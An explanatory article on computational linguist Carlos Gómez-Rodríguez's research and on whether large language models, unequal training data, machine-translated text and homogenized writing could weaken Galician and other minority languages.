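# Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez on language models and the survival of Galician and other minority languages

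## Who is Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez, and what does he say about AI and Galician?

Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez is a computational linguist at the Universidade da Coruña (UDC) in Galicia, in north-western Spain. Computational linguists write programs that analyse, translate or produce human language. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict a plausible continuation from very large amounts of text, most of it in English. Gómez-Rodríguez is associated with a warning that these models and the text they produce could weaken smaller languages, including Galician. His own writing on LLMs supports some steps of this argument but does not make the argument itself. Other people have made it, several of them in Galicia.

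He is a principal researcher at CITIC, the university's research centre for information and communication technologies, according to *Does AI Understand Us or Just Pretend To?* (CITIC, 2024), the announcement of a public lecture. He has also won Spain's National Research Award (CITIC, 2025). Much of his research concerns parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure. Given "The dog chased the cat", a parser should link "dog" to "chased" as its subject and "cat" to "chased" as its object. UDC's *Publicacións de Carlos Gómez Rodríguez* lists 152 items. Those from 2024 include a paper on strictly incremental parsing, in which the program analyses a sentence word by word as it reads, and a comparison of human-written and LLM-generated news text.

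A parser usually learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences with their structure marked, often by hand. This marking is slow and expensive, so many languages have little of it. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, speech or annotated data from which a program could learn. Several of Gómez-Rodríguez's papers address this shortage in Galician. They appear in *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Carlos Gómez Rodríguez*, a list from CITIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela. The earliest, from 2016, describes creating a Galician treebank from existing resources for neighbouring languages. Portuguese and Spanish sentences are structured much like Galician ones, so a parser trained on their treebanks should analyse much of a Galician sentence correctly. "New treebank or repurposed?", from 2018, considers the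 choice between building a new treebank and adapting existing ones for the Romance languages in general. Bertinho, a Galician language model, followed in 2021.

The UDC list also includes BERTbek, a language model for Uzbek that he and his co-authors presented in 2024 at a workshop on under-resourced languages. Uzbek is low-resource even though it has more than 30 million speakers, over ten times as many as Galician.

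### The situation of Galician

Galician is a Romance language that developed from the same medieval language as Portuguese. They are still close enough that Gamallo (2025), in *Estratégias para reforçar o galego através dos grandes modelos de linguagem*, treats them as neighbouring varieties and combines them in training language models. Centuries of contact have also brought Galician closer to Spanish, and its official spelling looks more like Spanish than Portuguese. Galicia has about 2.7 million inhabitants. Estimates usually put the number of people who can speak Galician at somewhat over two million, and nearly all of them also speak Spanish. Galicia's 1981 Statute of Autonomy makes both languages official, but linguists call Galician a minoritized language, meaning that a dominant language in the same territory restricts its use.

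Earlier technologies arrived in the dominant language too. Galician had a literary revival in the nineteenth century, with Rosalía de Castro's *Cantares gallegos* of 1863 as its landmark. When radio reached Galicia in the early 1930s, it broadcast in Spanish, with some Galician. The coup of 1936 and Franco's dictatorship ended this, and Galician didn't return to radio or reach television until several decades later, in the dictatorship's last years and the transition to democracy.

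In the latest official survey, which the Galician statistics institute (IGE) published in 2024, Spanish had more speakers than Galician for the first time. Young people use Galician least, so Spanish's lead is likely to grow as they replace older generations. For *Que facer co galego?* (2024), Praza Pública asked Henrique Monteagudo, Fernando Ramallo and Mónica Fernández Valencia, who heads an association of language-promotion workers, about the results. They called for changes in schools, protection for the Galician-speaking community and an effort to persuade society that the language is useful. Schools have been contentious since 2010, when a decree took the first step back from the gradual expansion of Galician in teaching. It also let schools with voluntary multilingual programmes devote up to a third of the timetable to a foreign language, generally English. The Council of Europe has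 repeatedly criticised the arrangement.

All this was well under way before anyone in Galicia had used a chatbot, so people who blame LLMs for the decline have to show that the models add to the existing causes.

### How an LLM learns, in his account

In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, a chapter for general readers, Gómez-Rodríguez (2025) begins with the Markov chain, which dates from 1906. To continue a text, a program looks at the last few words and checks which words have followed them before. In a Spanish corpus (a collection of texts) of one million words, the pair "unidos de" occurs 13 times: seven times before "Norteamérica", five before "América" and once before "trabajar". Dividing by 13 gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. The program picks the next word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If it looks only one or two words back, the text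 lacks direction. If it looks ten words back, it copies the corpus, because hardly any sequence of ten words occurs twice. When he used the Bible as the corpus and ten words of context, the program reproduced a passage word for word.

Neural networks avoid this problem by not relying on exact matches. They represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists, so a sentence about an "avión" (plane) helps the model continue one about an "aeroplano". A design called the Transformer then relates every word in a passage to all the others. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections in the network so that its predictions fit the corpus better. Meta trained its model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which Gómez-Rodríguez converts to between 7 and 10 trillion words, compared with an estimated 16 trillion in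 all the books in the world. Developers then tune the model with sample answers and human ratings of its output so that it reliably answers questions, whereas an untuned model might continue a question with more questions. He says this tuning makes the model more consistent but adds no new abilities.

This procedure favours languages with a lot of text, although nothing in it is specific to English or Spanish. In Gómez-Rodríguez's example, only three words follow "unidos de", and he attributes the poor variety to the small size of the corpus. More text would have shown more continuations and given better estimates of how likely each one is. Likewise, when the corpus for a whole language is small, rarer words and turns of phrase are the most likely to be missing.

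His second example is about the Tower of Hercules, the Roman lighthouse in his own city, A Coruña. He gave two models the opening "La torre de Hércules es". A small Spanish version of GPT-2, trained on 11.5 gigabytes of data, wrote fluent sentences that placed the tower in Alicante, Palma de Mallorca and Catalonia. BLOOM, a larger model trained on about 200 billion words, got the city right each time, though it also put the tower on an islet. Gómez-Rodríguez takes this as evidence that scale alone makes models more truthful. The example also suggests that models learn facts about a place like Galicia late, after they become fluent. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional text, because BLOOM is also a bigger network. Both models were also writing in Spanish, not Galician.

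### His public statements

In the talks and writing on record from 2024 and 2025, he discusses LLMs in general. He was due to lecture on "What's Behind the ChatGPT Revolution?" on 5 June 2024 at the headquarters of Afundación, a Galician foundation. CITIC said the talk would cover how such models work and whether they understand language or only appear to. Funcas, a research foundation of the Spanish savings banks, published the chapter in February 2025. CITIC reported that he spoke in March 2025 about the potential of LLMs at a Kyoto University workshop on data in the social sciences and humanities.

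No interview has been found in which he discusses how LLMs may affect Galician or any other minority language, although one may well exist. There is therefore no evidence so far that he has claimed that English-dominated models threaten such languages, that synthetic text (text written or translated by a machine) will degrade them, or that usage will become uniform. He leans against the last claim, since he rejects the common view that LLM text has to be bland.

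The chapter addresses one part of the argument, the concentration of power. Gómez-Rodríguez writes that the best models need so much computation that large technology companies are gaining a "de facto oligopoly", and that smaller models, some of them open source, had not caught up. He does not connect this with small languages. In the conclusion, he lists the oligopoly among the questions outside the chapter's scope, along with copyright, disinformation, jobs and the carbon footprint.

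In another passage, he is optimistic about languages in general. Rule-based programs needed experts to write separate rules for each language, and the statistical systems that followed were useless for any language missing from their training data. He says LLMs remove the need for specialised data for each task, language and field, and communicate with users in their own language. This benefits Galician because a general model can learn to summarise Galician texts without a collection of Galician texts and their summaries, which earlier programs required. The model still needs a good deal of ordinary Galician in its training data, and he doesn't say in the passage how much is enough.

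He makes no proposals for language policy in the chapter. He comes closest to asking something of governments in an aside on the history of neural networks, which most researchers had given up on before the breakthroughs of the 2010s. He takes their revival as proof that investment in basic research is worthwhile even when no application is in sight. He advises users to check what an LLM produces and never to leave an important decision to it.

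### Who makes the argument about Galician

Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), colleagues in the same city, gave an early version of the warning in slides for a talk in A Coruña on 17 October 2024. They noted that conversational AI had some 500 million users and that the world has about 7,000 languages, but ChatGPT officially supported only 60, and Galician was not one of them. They concluded that the most advanced LLMs prioritize widely spoken languages and neglect minority ones such as Galician, which worsens their existing under-representation. Official support is a rough measure, since a chatbot can often write in languages that its maker does not list, but it does show which languages a company has committed to.

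A year later the Instituto da Lingua Galega, a research institute in Santiago de Compostela, held a symposium on the opportunities and risks of AI for Galician. In *IA e linguas minoritarias*, Carmen García Mateo (2025), who works on speech technology at the University of Vigo, described a growing technological inequality between languages, including Spain's co-official ones. She argues that translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis have all improved greatly, but some languages have gained much more than others, so a language can fall behind even as its tools get better. In her subtitle, she nonetheless presents AI as an opportunity for minority languages not to be left behind.

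The fear about vocabulary comes from a different source, Vivek Badrinath, who heads the GSMA, the trade body of mobile phone operators. In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje para comunidades lingüísticas pequeñas*, Badrinath (2026) argued that communities risk losing vocabularies shaped by historical events, migrations and political legacies unless LLMs better reflect local languages and cultures. In *Challenges facing digital language technologies*, Yvette Bürki, a linguist at the University of Bern, describes a powerful economic network that supports English in language technology and, to a lesser extent, Spanish.

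Together, these statements and how LLMs work form an argument that nobody named here has made in full. Some of its steps come from a particular author, and others have to be added to make the argument coherent.

1. An LLM follows the statistics of its training text, so it produces common forms often and rare forms seldom. Gómez-Rodríguez explains this.
2. The leading models give priority to widely spoken languages and neglect Galician, as Bao and colleagues hold.
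3. The models therefore work less well in Galician than in English or Spanish, and their Galician is poorer in vocabulary and idiom. This is an inference from the first two premises.
4. Galician speakers, who also know Spanish, will tend to use whichever language gets the better answer. This is an assumption about behaviour.
5. Synthetic text in Galician goes onto the web, where people read it and later models learn from it, so its defects spread. This too needs separate evidence.
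6. A few large companies control the best models, as Gómez-Rodríguez observes, and a market of some two million people gives them little reason to put things right. The second half of this premise is an addition to what he writes.

Conclusion: unless someone intervenes, LLMs will reduce both how much people use Galician and how varied and distinct it remains.

The conclusion combines two harms that could occur separately. People might switch to Spanish while the remaining Galician stays as rich as ever, or they might keep writing Galician that machines have made more uniform. Reducing the first harm could even worsen the second, since a chatbot with fluent but impoverished Galician would give speakers less reason to switch but would put more of that Galician into circulation.

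A model trained on little Galician text won't necessarily write poor Galician, and his own research shows why. If a parser for Galician can learn from Portuguese and Spanish treebanks, an LLM trained on vast amounts of Portuguese and Spanish text starts with a large advantage in Galician. It would not have that advantage in Basque, which is unrelated to either language. But because Galician and Spanish are so similar, a Spanish word will often be plausible in a Galician sentence, so the model may use one and a bilingual reader may not notice.

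English also matters less in Galicia than the warning usually implies. Few families there are likely to give up Galician for English; those who stop speaking it switch to Spanish, which Bürki lists among the languages with economic backing. A bilingual speaker who finds that a chatbot answers better in Spanish can easily switch mid-conversation, unlike someone who speaks only a small language.

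## Could English-dominated models and synthetic text push out a smaller language?

### Unequal data

How well a chatbot writes Galician depends largely on how much Galician its developers trained it on. In *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician*, Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) used a corpus of 2.1 billion words, the largest open collection of Galician text, to train the first two generative models in the language. Gómez-Rodríguez estimates that Llama 3 learned from 7 to 10 trillion words, roughly 3,300 to 4,800 times as many. If Meta had included the whole Galician corpus, it would have made up 0.02% to 0.03% of the model's training text.

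The comparison is rough, because Llama 3's corpus covers many languages and the Galician one leaves out text that its compilers could not release openly. Shares by language are available for two older models. According to Gamallo and colleagues, English made up 92.65% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.7% for Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2. German made up 0.17% of Llama 2's data, about one five-hundredth of the English share, and Galician made up only a trace.

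The kind of text a model is trained on matters too. About 65% of the Galician corpus comes from web crawls (bulk downloads of web pages), 12% from government and only 0.3%, or 7.3 million words, from books. Many languages are worse off. Cuesta (2026), in *La IA en el futur de les llengües europees no hegemòniques*, notes that the data for some of them is often limited to religious texts, legal documents and Wikipedia articles that may have been machine-translated.

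Catalan gives some idea of how the shortage affects quality. Abellà (2026), in *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l'accent*, reports a test of 40 AI systems by Accent Obert, the organisation for Catalan online that Abellà directs. On average, the systems did 27% worse in Catalan than in English, and translation into Catalan was more than 40 points behind. The 27% is an average over very different systems. The best scored 70% to 75% in Catalan, Meta's Llama 51% and Microsoft's Phi 4 38%. Someone who uses one of the best probably meets a smaller gap, though Abellà applies the 27% to anyone who asks ChatGPT for help in Catalan.

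Language models still make mistakes in Catalan. *Do you have questions about standard Catalan?* (2025), an article in the Barcelona newspaper Ara, reported that ChatGPT gets the rules of standard Catalan wrong and attributes false definitions to the official dictionary.

The gap with English doesn't depend only on the number of speakers. Danish has about six million speakers to Catalan's ten million, but its gap was half as large in the same test. Abellà credits the Danish state, which paid for good Danish corpora and negotiated with technology companies. Danes also do most of their schooling and business in Danish, while Catalan speakers do much of theirs in Spanish, so Danes may produce more text per person in their own language. Galician speakers are in the same position as Catalan speakers, and there are far fewer of them.

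When a language has little text, a model may also need more tokens, and so more computation, to process it. Before training a model, developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, most of the merges produce English words, so a common English word becomes one token while a word in a small language stays in several pieces. Galician benefits from sharing words with Spanish and Portuguese. "Casa" (house) is the same in all three, so it probably gets a token of its own. "Xente" (people), which Spanish spells "gente", is more likely to be split.

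Companies usually charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once. A 1,000-word document takes 1,500 tokens at 1.5 tokens per word, but 3,000 at 3 tokens per word. The higher rate doubles the price and leaves less room for the rest of the conversation.

Accuracy tends to fall as well. *The Token Tax* (2025) compares 10 models in five subjects, and in all 50 combinations the models did worse in languages that needed more tokens per word. Only 12 of the 50 results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. Languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training data, so these results don't show that the extra tokens caused the errors.

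Developers can reduce the number of tokens per word without collecting much more text. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a new tokenizer cut the average for eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. Large languages can have high counts too. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used on average 50% more tokens than the median model for the EU's 24 official languages. The excess was 92% for German and only 11% for Bulgarian, which has far fewer speakers. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee a low count. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), DeepSeek V3 was among the least efficient models on Ukrainian despite its vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Since Galician shares so much spelling with two large languages, high token counts are probably a small problem for it compared with the shortage of text.

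### Which language people use with a chatbot

A chatbot that works better in Spanish harms Galician only if speakers respond by using Spanish more. No survey or usage data has been found on which language Galician, Catalan or Basque speakers use with chatbots, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The closest case comes from Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where people commonly use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento on Aruba). For *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), Bush, Minnaar and colleagues asked 42 university students which language they preferred in different settings. Most named the creole for friends (83%) and family (74%), and Dutch for university (60%). For AI, 67% named English, which didn't come first in any other setting.

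The students also had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot that answered in whatever language they had just used. English dominated both, though this may have been partly because the chatbot opened in English. When the subject changed from university life to local food and culture, the creole and Spanish together rose from 15% to 24% of messages. The rise was not statistically significant for the whole group, but it was for the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5. Bush and colleagues suggest that students may use English because they assume, rightly, that chatbots work best in it. They did not test this, but they cite work by Choi and colleagues in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't expect a system to handle.

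There is much more data on whole countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who chatted mainly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population who knew English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower. People rarely used a language other than English unless models scored at least about 65 in it on a standard test, and above that level use generally rose with the score.

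This is consistent with people switching from their own language when a model handles it badly. But the languages that models handle well also tend to be spoken in richer countries, and Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim. Models have also improved since 2024. The study measures the use of English, so it provides little evidence about Galicians who type in Spanish.

Other people may not use a poor service at all. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, found that 9.9% of people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, against 21.3% elsewhere. After they allowed for income, electricity, internet access and age, the remaining gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the actual rate in those countries, though the uncertainty is wide (4% to 38%). Galician speakers are less likely to give up on AI, because they can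 use it in Spanish.

They are also used to switching. Ara reported from an official survey that only 13% of people who can speak Catalan keep to it when someone answers them in Spanish. A chatbot removes this pressure because it normally answers in the language of the question, but habit and default settings remain. Only one in five devices in the Catalan-speaking territories has Catalan as its preferred language, according to Abellà. In Ikusiker's *Unibertsitateko panela* (2025), a survey of university students in the Basque Country, 72% said the last thing they had watched online was in Spanish, and 19% said English. These people had good Spanish content long before chatbots, so a chatbot fluent in Galician might still get most of its questions in Spanish.

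Abellà imagines a student who asks ChatGPT in Catalan about the post-war history of her village and gets a correct but slightly imprecise answer. Next time, without thinking about it, she asks in Spanish or English. Abellà calls this "displacement by friction". Catalan loses if she would otherwise have talked to her grandmother or her teacher, but not if she would have searched the web in Spanish. Researchers could test the idea by following the same speakers before and after a model improves in their language. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models as a natural experiment of this kind.

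### Machine text as training data

Even if nobody switches, new models that train on machine-written Galician will learn the old ones' mistakes and lose some of their rarer words.

The extreme case is model collapse. Suppose that "orballo", a Galician word for drizzle, is one word in every 1,000 of some human text, and that a model learns this rate perfectly. The model writes a new text of 1,000 words, and a second model learns from that text alone. There is a 37% chance that the text doesn't contain "orballo", so the second model never learns the word and can't pass it on to a third. If the word survives this round, it may still disappear in a later one. Over many rounds, rare words drop out and common ones take their place. With a larger sample of 10,000 words, the chance of missing "orballo" falls to about 1 in 22,000. Real LLMs add errors of their own and often favour likely words when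 they write, which speeds up the loss.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, produced model collapse in a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors kept growing when machine text replaced human text, but levelled off when it was added to the human text.

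Galician is therefore unlikely to collapse in this sense, because its 2.1 billion words will still be available to train the next model. But machine text can still dilute them. If a hypothetical language starts with 2.1 billion human-written words, and over five years people add 0.25 billion and machines add 1 billion, machine text would make up about 30% of the total. The same billion words added to a corpus of 10 trillion would make up about 0.01%.

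The example makes English look safer than it is, because machines also produce far more text in English than in Galician. It would take about 4.3 trillion added words to bring the larger corpus to 30% machine text. The danger depends on the ratio of machine text to human text, which is likely to be higher in a small language, where few people write and anyone can machine-translate a whole website in an afternoon.

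Machine translation was common on the web well before ChatGPT. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one translation found online. Of these, 57.1% belonged to sets with versions in three or more languages. The translations in such sets tended to be worse, which suggests that machines produced them, and they made up a large part of all web text in lower-resource languages. Because the study left out every sentence without a translation, people who have read the 57.1% as the machine-translated share of the entire web are mistaken.

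Small Wikipedias have the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, as Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. The editor who ran the Greenlandic edition asked for it to be closed because people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it. For comparison, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used detection software on new English articles from August 2024 and flagged just over 5% as AI-generated. The difference is very large, though the two can't be compared exactly because the African figures are editors' estimates and cover entire editions, not just new articles.

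These languages have much less text than Galician. Encyclopedias make up only about 3% of the Galician corpus, so even a badly contaminated Wikipedia would do limited damage. Web crawls make up 65%, so contamination there is a bigger worry.

### How AI can help a smaller language

An LLM needs much less text in a new language if it has already been trained on others. Pilar Manchón, who directs AI research strategy at Google, says in Ara's interview *AI* (2025) that a trained model can learn another language from very little data. Work on Basque supports this. Gamallo and colleagues report that the Latxa team continued training Meta's Llama 2 on only 288 million words of Basque, about a seventh of the size of the Galician corpus. The result was the best set of Basque models at the time. Basque has no known relatives, so resemblance to another language can't explain the success.

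Galician models can also draw on text in closely related languages. *Grandes modelos de língua* (Gamallo, 2024) lists 3 billion words each of Galician and Portuguese for Carvalho, a small model for the two languages. Bush and colleagues review research finding that text in other languages can help a low-resource language as much as enlarging its own corpus by up to a third, and that similar languages help most. For Galician, a third would be another 700 million words, which is useful but tiny compared with a gap of several thousand times.

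Manchón also explains why a large company may not support a smaller language. She says Google tries to cover as many languages as it can, but "in accordance with market and product priorities". She says any university or public body can instead build its own model from free resources. García Mateo is less confident, and says public and community projects have great difficulty competing with the large corporations.

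Translation may be the most direct way to help Galician. A Galician company can write its website in Galician and have a machine produce the Spanish and English versions, and a reader can get a foreign article in Galician within seconds. Both remove a practical reason for using Spanish. Translation out of Galician also encourages people to write in it, but translation into Galician adds machine text to the web. In the Accent Obert test, translation into Catalan was also the task where models fell furthest behind their results in English.

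Synthetic text can even improve a model if developers choose where to use it. In back-translation, they take sentences that people wrote in Galician, machine-translate them into Spanish, and train a new system to turn the Spanish back into the original Galician. The machine's errors are all in the Spanish, so the new system learns to write Galician the way people do. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, used this method for Turkish-to-English translation and raised the score by 2.1 to 3.4 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

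Developers can also filter out bad machine text before training. In the invented example, a filter that removed 90% of the machine text and kept all of the human text would cut the machine share from 30% to 4%. A real filter would do worse, because much machine-made Galician is grammatical, and an automatic test for unusual wording may reject a human writer's dialect while accepting a fluent translation full of Spanish idioms. Someone who knows Galician well would have to check what the filter removes.

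## Do language models make everyone's writing more alike?

Machine-generated text can be fluent and correct but still vary less than what people write. Gómez-Rodríguez has published several studies of this, more than on any other step in the argument about Galician, but all of them use English text.

### Machine-written news and stories

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, compared the writing of six models with that of New York Times journalists. For the final version, published in 2024, they collected 13,371 articles from October 2023 to January 2024, all newer than the models, so no model could have memorised them. They gave each model an article's headline and first three words and had it write the opening paragraph. Four models were different sizes of Meta's first Llama, and the others were Falcon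 and Mistral. All six were base models, not yet tuned to follow instructions.

The journalists used a richer vocabulary, averaging 491 different words per 1,000, compared with 424 to 466 for the models. Their sentence lengths also varied more, while the models wrote more sentences of 10 to 30 words. In most respects, the models resembled one another more than they resembled the journalists.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the journalists had an advantage, since they knew the whole story and the models had only a headline and three words. They also urge caution in applying the results to other languages or to text other than news.

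Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, tested tuned models on fiction. The task was to imitate John Kennedy Toole in a story about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Twelve models wrote five stories each, and five creative-writing students wrote one each. Ten students, including the five writers, marked the stories without being told which were human. GPT-4 averaged 80.2 points out of 100, Anthropic's Claude 74.4 and the students 70.1. The students scored highest for originality, with 8.0 out of 10 against GPT-4's 7.6, but with so few ratings the difference was not statistically significant.

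The models date from April 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a chatbot could already write a story that trained readers found original. But the raters marked each story separately, so their marks don't show whether GPT-4's five stories resembled one another.

### Later work by his group

At the Kyoto workshop in March 2025, Gómez-Rodríguez presented the first results of his group's comparison of human and machine text. CITIC gave no figures, but reported that he named studying more languages as one direction for further research. Two later papers from his group still use only English, partly because their method needs a very detailed computer grammar, and only the English grammar is large enough to analyse about 94% of news text.

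In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) ran this grammar on the texts from the earlier news study. They measured variety with the Shannon index, which is zero if a writer uses a single construction and rises as the writer uses more constructions more evenly. The journalists scored 3.34 and the models 3.22 to 3.28, a small but reliable difference. A writer who used 28 constructions equally often would score about the same as the journalists, and one who used 25 to 27 would score about the same as the models.

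Five of the six models used a more varied mix of grammatical word classes, such as verbs that take an object, than the journalists did. But each model alone had a narrower vocabulary than the journalists, leaving out 5,300 to 6,200 dictionary entries that they used and adding only 2,000 to 2,700 that they did not. A sample drawn from all six models had a wider vocabulary than the journalists, so less vocabulary may disappear if people use several different models than if everyone uses the same one.

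Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 individual journalists. The journalists differed more from one another than from a model, and the models hardly differed from one another. A model therefore looks like an "average" author.

The second paper, *More Aligned, Less Diverse* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), adds New York Times articles from 2025 and six newer, tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The journalists' writing had barely changed since 2023, but the newer models were less varied than the old ones in grammar and especially in the classes of words they used. About 32% of the journalists' sentences and 35% to 39% of the old models' had 15 words or fewer, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models'. The newer models also used fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Gude and colleagues suspect this is because developers had trained the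 models to avoid inventing facts.

It isn't clear how much of the change is due to tuning. The newer models also differed from the old ones in training data and often in size. The old models continued a text, while the new ones were told to write as a "professional journalist" and produce a paragraph of several sentences. Those instructions may themselves have discouraged fragments and very short sentences. A fairer test would compare the tuned and untuned versions of the same model.

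### Is machine text an "average"?

In his 2025 chapter, Gómez-Rodríguez argues that nothing prevents an LLM from making a very unusual choice, because it draws each word at random according to its probability. He calls it a widespread myth that LLMs always choose the most probable word and so can't be creative. He quotes and disagrees with the writer Ted Chiang, who argued in The New Yorker that a model averages other writers' choices and that this average is as uninteresting as possible.

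Suppose writers of Galician call drizzle "orballo" 80% of the time and "poalla" 20% of the time (the shares are invented). A model that has learned these shares and samples from them will also write "poalla" 20% of the time, whereas an average in Chiang's sense would never include it.

Developers can change the odds with a setting called temperature. The program raises each word's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives "orballo" 94% and "poalla" 6%, and the Shannon index for this choice falls from 0.50 to 0.22. At temperature 2, "orballo" has 67% and "poalla" 33%.

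His group used a temperature of 0.7 in the news studies, which would turn probabilities of 80% and 20% into 88% and 12%. They also limited the models to the most likely words, which together make up about 90% of the probability. At a temperature of 0.5, this limit would remove "poalla" altogether. Some of the uniformity they measured probably comes from these settings and would shrink at a higher temperature.

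A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely. If "orballo" has a 79% chance, "poalla" 20% and a wrong word 1%, then at temperature 2 the wrong word's chance rises to 7%. This may help explain a finding by Guo and colleagues that changing the temperature isn't enough to restore lost variety. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) cite that finding in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They also disagree with Gómez-Rodríguez on the main point, and argue that predicting the next word itself favours likely continuations and smooths over unusual ones. His account is more accurate for a model that has learned the right shares and runs at temperature 1. In practice, models often run at lower temperatures and have seen too little of the rarer forms to learn their shares well.

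But even a model that keeps every word's share correct can make texts more alike. Suppose the 80% and 20% come from ten writers, eight who always write "orballo" and two who always write "poalla". If all ten let a model write for them at temperature 1, "poalla" keeps its 20% share overall, but everyone now uses both words in the same proportion, and a reader can no longer tell the writers apart by which word they use.

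Gómez-Rodríguez can therefore reject the "average" in his chapter and still find an "average" author in the paper he wrote with Zamaraeva. The chapter rejects Chiang's use of the word, which means that each choice is average. The paper measures how often constructions occur across many sentences, and the frequencies of a model that draws on everyone's habits fall between those of individual writers. In the example, the model is 20 percentage points from a writer who always uses "orballo" and 80 from one who always uses "poalla", while those two writers are 100 apart.

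It also explains why a single machine text can seem original. A story involves hundreds of choices like this one. Even at temperature 0.5, a model that makes 100 of them will choose the rarer option about six times, and a reader who sees only that story may find it fresh. Someone who reads a thousand such stories will notice that they have about the same number of surprises, often of the same kind. Ideas can converge in the same way. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike.

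### What tuning adds

Tuning changes the shares themselves, because it raises the probability of the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. If raters slightly prefer texts with the familiar word, tuning might triple the odds in its favour. "Orballo" would then be twelve times as likely as "poalla" instead of four times, which would raise its share from 80% to 92%. At temperature 0.5, its share would be more than 99%. This could happen even if no rater disliked "poalla". Developers tune models to be consistent, and this probably also reduces variety somewhat.

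Two studies provide better evidence for this than the comparison of old and new models. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, describe an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote with a tuned model, an untuned model or no help. Those who used the tuned model produced less varied texts than either other group. Gude and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who looked at successive stages of tuning and found that learning from human ratings significantly reduced the variety of a model's output.

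### When people use a model to rewrite their text

Many people who use a chatbot for writing draft something themselves and ask the chatbot to improve it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied how this affects the text. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version in August 2026.

They gave each text a complexity score based on its vocabulary and sentence structure, and calculated how widely the scores varied. Then they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the final version, reports that the variance fell by 21% to 50%. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical distance of a text's score from the average fell by less, about 11% to 29%. The meaning stayed largely the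 same. In 87% of cases, the original and rewritten texts scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning.

A storyteller on Reddit wrote that some leather straps "only gave a stained squeak". A model asked to rephrase the story changed this to "emitted a faint squeak". If the writer meant "strained", as they may have, the model removed a mistake, but it also replaced an odd phrase with one that anybody might have written.

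The rewriting also removed clues about the writers. Programs that guess a writer's age, politics or personality from a text were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. The programs still did no worse than chance, so some clues survived.

In the 2025 version, Sourati and colleagues report results for 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text, using Reddit stories and research abstracts. Variance fell in 11, significantly in ten, and rose in one. In a separate set of personal essays, GPT-3.5 left variance almost unchanged. All three models are now old, and they were only told to rephrase the text or to correct its grammar and style. Asking a current model to fix only the spelling should reduce variance much less.

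It is harder to establish whether people's writing as a whole has become more uniform. Sourati and colleagues also looked at Reddit stories, local American news and research abstracts from 2018 onwards, which make up most of the more than 880,000 texts in the study. Variance fell in all three after the release of ChatGPT. But it had already been falling for years in the abstracts, and the amount of AI-written text didn't predict the changes in local news. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because the model's intervention was the only thing that changed.

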